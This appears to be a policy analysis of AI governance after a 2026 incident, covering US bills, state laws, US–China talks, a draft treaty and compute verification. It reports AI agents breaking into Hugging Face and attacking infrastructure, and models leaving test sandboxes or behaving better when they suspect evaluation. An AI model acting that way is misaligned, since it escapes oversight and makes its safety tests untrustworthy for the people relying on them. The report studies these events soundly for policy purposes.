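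On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to prove if the model hid what it was doing. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company's chief executive had signed "Pacing the Frontier" less than three months earlier, but it is difficult to see how a government with so little power could pace AI development. Anthropic may have thought a weak law had a better chance of passing than a strong one.

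In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that a strong AI law had become much more likely. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though such a poll doesn't measure how much they would give up for them.

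By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

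In the same week, a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the deadline's legal basis is the June order, a company could probably refuse. But the companies had seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's best models off the market in a day, and may not want to risk refusing.

### State laws

The only lasting binding rules came from the states, which had started work on them well before July. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, and in 2028 it will become the first state to require annual independent audits. The Illinois governor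 signed the law in July, but bills usually spend months in the legislature before they are signed.

On September 3 the main sponsors of these laws called the break-ins a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Yet their laws would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the July incident, and Covino and colleagues point out that even a required report need only be a summary. The legislators had set the reporting thresholds for disasters, and the first real case was a near miss. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes, and a state could do the same by lowering its threshold.

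### Sorting the responses

The next table sorts the main responses by kind, counting a bill that hasn't passed as a statement.

| Response | Date | Time after July 21 | Kind | Already under way in July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on review of new models | June 2 | Before | Voluntary change | Yes |
| Restriction on Anthropic's models | June 12–30 | Before | Binding rule | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training | By July 30 | About a week | Voluntary change | No |
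| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 28 | 1 week | Statement | Probably |
| White House review framework | August 4 | 2 weeks | Voluntary change | Yes |
| OpenAI delays Astra | August 7 | 2½ weeks | Voluntary change | Partly |
| METR and Redwood's report | August 26 | 5 weeks | Investigation | No |
| Coxon's and Hubinger's posts | September 8 | 7 weeks | Statement | Unclear |
| Sanders's proposed ban | By September 9 | Within 7 weeks | Statement | Unclear |
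| FTC subpoenas confirmed | Mid-October | 12 weeks | Investigation | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bill leaks | October 16 | 12 weeks | Statement | Unclear |
| Three frontier AI bills | By December 4 | 19 weeks | Statement | Partly |
| Deadline for outside auditors | Early December | 19 weeks | Between voluntary and binding | Unclear |
| New York and Illinois laws take effect | January 1, 2027 | 23 weeks | Binding rule | Yes |

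Nothing in the table is both clearly binding and clearly a result of the July incident. The two responses that most plainly resulted from it, OpenAI's pause and the outside investigation, came quickly and depended on OpenAI's consent.

The responses already under way are harder to interpret. A critic can leave them out, since the break-ins didn't cause them. But the coordination argument is about danger in general, and the officials and state legislators who acted before July were responding to what AI could already do. On that view, the June restriction supports the argument, because the government acted on a demonstrated ability without waiting for anyone to use it.

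### Whether the models improved

Developers also appear to have reduced the behavior itself. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the July test more than a hundredfold.

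A 92% reduction within months in the behavior that had just caused a scandal is real progress if the measurement is sound. But Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion that it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in actual use.

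In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 would still leave the sandbox 39% of the time whenever it believed the situation was real. The measured rate of 3.1% would then mean that suspicion of a test stopped it in 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have left. The British figure doesn't rule this out, but a model can mention that it might be in a test without behaving well for that reason. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%. If it is among the models that voice less suspicion, suspicion is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

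Even if the true rate is only 3.1%, when 100 agents each face such a situation once, there is a 96% chance that at least one will leave the sandbox, assuming their chances are independent. In July one agent's discovery was enough, because it could tell the others. Normal safeguards should lower the rate in practice, but longer and harder tasks may raise it.

### Two readings of the same five months

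An optimist can point out that all this happened without a mass disaster. In 2022 Thomas Larsen thought an AI warning shot unlikely, but expected that one would make developers more careful. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and it did become more careful. Within five weeks it had paused training, paid for much more monitoring and let outsiders investigate. Within five months Congress had bills that would let the government block a model. Attempts to override stronger state laws were also dropped, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a remarkable political shift. Governments did far less in the first five months after Molina and Rowland's paper on the ozone layer.

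Pessimists can point to fewer events. Both companies resumed work and released stronger models in the autumn, METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and Congress passed no law. If the November forecasts are right and people have about a year, the 19 weeks between the disclosure and the December bills equal about a third of the time remaining. Axios had reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, which suggests how much a serious slowdown would have put at risk.

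The two readings mostly agree about the facts and disagree about what should have happened by now. A defender of the coordination argument expects the response to match the danger that people can see. In July people saw stolen test answers, so by that standard a partial response was about right. But this defense can excuse any weak response on the grounds that the danger was not yet plain enough. To be useful as a forecast, the argument has to imply that a worse incident would quickly produce binding limits.

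There is some evidence for that, but not much. The Commerce Department took a day to restrict Anthropic's models in June, so officials can act quickly when they have a power and want to use it. After the break-ins, they had no comparable power over what a company does inside its own laboratory, and the new Congress that could create one doesn't meet until January.

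## United States and China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Even a strict American law would leave open JD Vance's question of what happens if the United States pauses and China does not. The two governments have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither had agreed to limit the AI it builds.

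### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests they did so because China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

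In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the talks resumed, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The promise was easy to make because it required neither side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

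Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. Expectations for the first meeting were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought it might settle a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

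The leaders made this agreement two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused the agreement, but it may explain why officials focused on incidents when they met in September.

### The September agreement

After a weekend of talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the top two AI powers to be more transparent with each other, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese side reported only that the two men had discussed AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of a round of trade negotiations.

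Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments published lists of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe the AI agreement in nearly the same words.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
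| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text still used "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a dialogue on it is not necessarily about machines that outperform people at everything.

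The two militaries also agreed to finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts saw such working-level contacts as the most useful part of a summit without major breakthroughs. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise began with a hotline in 1963.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The governments did not agree to slow down, cap the size of training runs or let anyone inspect a data centre. They also did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to count as one, or what each side would tell the other.

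The two governments also disagree about who should set any broader rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit lists appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported.

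### How the two leaders describe the danger

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He has resisted calls to slow development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. In Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could hold the technology back, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The same day, he told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good.

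Xi has said consistently that AI must stay under human control. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). His position sounds closer to what AI safety researchers want, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a loss of control is, or what he would give up to prevent one. China also trails in advanced chips, so it would benefit from a limit on the leading country even if Xi thought the danger was small.

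### An alert channel without a threshold

Bessent gave the fullest account of the talks in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned against illusions because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

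A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither the staffing of the channel nor the procedure after an alert was public. These details matter because a trade official who receives a warning may not know which data centre to call, and a soldier may treat the warning as the start of an attack.

In the July break-in, American officials would have had nothing to pass on through the channel until OpenAI had traced its agents and chosen to disclose its role. Neither government can warn the other until a company notices the problem and reports it, so the channel would work better if both countries had laws requiring companies to report.

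The channel could be most useful when a country can't tell an accident from an attack. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days suspecting American intelligence. A prompt warning could have calmed them if they believed it. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a convincing warning might have to include logs of what the model did. Sharing those logs would show a rival how capable the model was, a trade-off between transparency and security that also troubled the negotiators of 1946.

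### What happened in Shenzhen

The leaders met on November 19, but the meeting produced little detail on AI. Trump said afterwards that they had not discussed what "minimum" guardrails would mean, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account of the meeting quotes Xi only on human control of AI in general and doesn't mention a military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither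 side had explained how the agreement would work. Giving a person ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine would technically count as human involvement, and outsiders couldn't easily check even that.

Both governments had promised another exchange in their dialogue by the end of November. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, and officials may have counted that conversation as the promised exchange. By early December there was no public record of a separate session, an exchange of testing methods or a working alert channel. The two sides missed the first deadline they had set themselves unless they met privately or the Shenzhen conversation counted.

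The two countries continued to compete around the time of the meeting. Three days beforehand, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders made warm gestures but did not settle the dispute over chips. Bessent said that staying ahead was America's best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

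### What a treaty to stop the race might contain

The most detailed public proposal for a stronger agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable until people knew how to proceed safely. Everyone could keep using safe existing systems.

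The draft would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The upper limit is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Owners would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

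Some arithmetic shows why the draft sets the bar for registration so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The time a run needs is then

time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

| H100 chips | Approximate power use | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years |
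| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 7 hours | 4 weeks |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Someone with 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned threshold, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find them. Someone with a thousand chips would need a month and could run them in an ordinary commercial building. A company with a large data centre could reach the threshold in less than a day, so inspectors would have to watch large data centres continuously.

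A limit on computing weakens as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is more than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This is probably its most difficult provision, because researchers can start work on a new algorithm with only a whiteboard, and a government can easily abuse the power to police ideas.

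Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. A year later that warning looks justified, because existing models can already do much of the work of AI research without another large training run. Inspectors would have to work out whether a data centre was running permitted models to answer customers' questions or to develop better algorithms.

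The draft also provides for action against any country that refuses to join and builds superintelligence, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. Its drafters accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### Counting chips, watching buildings and checking the work

Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen so much else. AI negotiators have the same problem, but the hardware needed to train a leading model makes checking easier. Training takes many specialised chips, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large groups of them need a lot of power and cooling. A treaty could combine several ways of checking compliance.

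| Method | What it could find | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' and customs records | Where new chips go | Mostly, but many older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centres | Yes |
| Inspectors who count chips on site | Missing or extra chips | Yes, if the host country lets them in |
| Timed signals to a chip | Whether a chip has left its declared region | In simple forms |
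| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Hidden sites and banned research | Yes, but unreliable |
| Re-running parts of a training run | False records of how a company trained a model | On small models |
| Sealed monitors on cables between chips | Secret training | No, engineers still have to build and test them |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden uses of a chip | Only partly, and replacing old chips would take years |

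The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip responds to a signal within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. The chip must hold a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine, or the owner could use a machine closer to the sender to respond in the chip's place.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed making chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The company would also keep records of its training, and inspectors could repeat short stretches to see whether the records matched the snapshots. They would not have to repeat everything. If a company falsifies a share f of its records and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of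 catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a company has a data centre with 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for forbidden training. Those 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's upper limit in about four weeks. Checking 300 random records in that time would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching the company. If it diverted 10% of its chips, 29 checks would give the same chance. But these checks can only detect cheating on chips that inspectors know about, so the chip count comes first.

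The remaining difficulty is repeating the work without seeing it, because a company's training records contain its most valuable secrets and no American developer would show them to a Chinese inspector. One idea is to check the records on separate computers that both countries have examined and neither can secretly alter. The computers would report only whether the records were accurate. In 1946 the physicist Skobeltsyn doubted that any inspecting body could be neutral, and people would have the same doubt about the computers and their builders.

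Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND in 2025, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that countries could eventually check each other's compliance through six largely independent layers of verification, some built into chips or attached to them and others relying on people. But many of the devices needed still have to be built and tested against determined attempts to cheat.

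The United States and China could check a crude agreement now. They could freeze construction of the largest data centres and verify the freeze with satellites and inspectors. They could also shut some sites down completely and monitor their power use, because a building that draws almost no power isn't training anything. It would be much harder to keep data centres running and check that they were used only for permitted purposes. Companies would prefer that arrangement, but it depends most heavily on equipment that doesn't exist yet.

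### Whether the rivals have reason to make a deal

Pessimists can point to the chip restrictions that Washington announced three days before a friendly summit. AI helps armies choose targets and break into computers, so a country that stopped improving its AI would worry about losing a war. Each government also suspects the other's motives for wanting talks. American officials can see Chinese calls for restraint as a way to catch up, and Chinese officials can see the export controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

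Those who expect a deal reply that an AI beyond anyone's control would also harm the country that built it. Unlike a trade concession, helping another country prevent this would benefit the country that helped. Xiao similarly argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much in 1963 as the United States and China do now, and they still signed a nuclear test ban.

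The two governments have so far agreed to a dialogue, an alert line and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions. These measures would suit two countries preparing to cooperate just as well as two that meant to race but wanted to avoid an accidental war, so they don't show which the governments intend. Stronger evidence of cooperation would be a concession by one of them, such as letting foreign experts test an unreleased model or delaying a data centre while the other did the same.

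Agreement depends heavily on how dangerous the leaders think AI is. In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries, a leader who put the chance of disaster at 10% preferred a race to a mutual halt. If Trump really dismisses the threat to humanity, he has no reason to accept burdensome limits, even with perfect verification. If he came to believe in it, verification would become the main obstacle. Governments would be wise to develop the missing verification equipment before then, since it costs little compared with a large data centre and developing it commits nobody to a treaty.

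### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that countries might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or the chips, and finally bomb the data centre. They argue that this threat would deter both sides from trying to race ahead.

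They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the situation between the leading powers, because a large data centre is easy to find and hard to defend. To make that situation more stable, they advise governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

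The idea appeals to people who doubt that the United States and China will ever trust each other. Each country would hold back out of fear of the other, and either could make its threat without waiting for a signed agreement.

The main objection is that a training run that will produce superintelligence, unlike a nuclear missile in flight, may be impossible to recognize, because it may look much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised doubts of this kind in a 2025 reply, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a harmless training run if it acts on suspicion.

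An example with invented figures shows how often sabotage could hit harmless projects. Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival won the race, and sabotage would always work but bring an average loss of 20, counting the risk of retaliation. The country then gains by attacking any project with more than a 20% chance of being decisive. Suppose also that 10 projects out of 200 are decisive, and its spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They will flag 9 of the decisive projects and 19 of the harmless ones. Each flagged project has a 32% chance of being decisive, so the country attacks all 28, and about two thirds of its attacks hit harmless projects. If the spies were right 99% of the time, about one attack in six would hit a harmless project.

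Better information would therefore make deterrence safer, but the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to conceal information. A developer that expects sabotage may bury its data centres or scatter its chips among many small sites, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. An attacker could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets. Sabotage also works poorly against progress in algorithms, because destroying chips does not erase methods that researchers have already learned.

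The MIRI draft also ultimately relies on the threat of force, so the two plans are more alike than their reputations suggest. They differ mainly in whether governments agree on a limit before anyone threatens to enforce it. A written limit on computing would partly answer the objection, because inspectors can count the chips a country is running far more easily than spies can judge how close it is to superintelligence.
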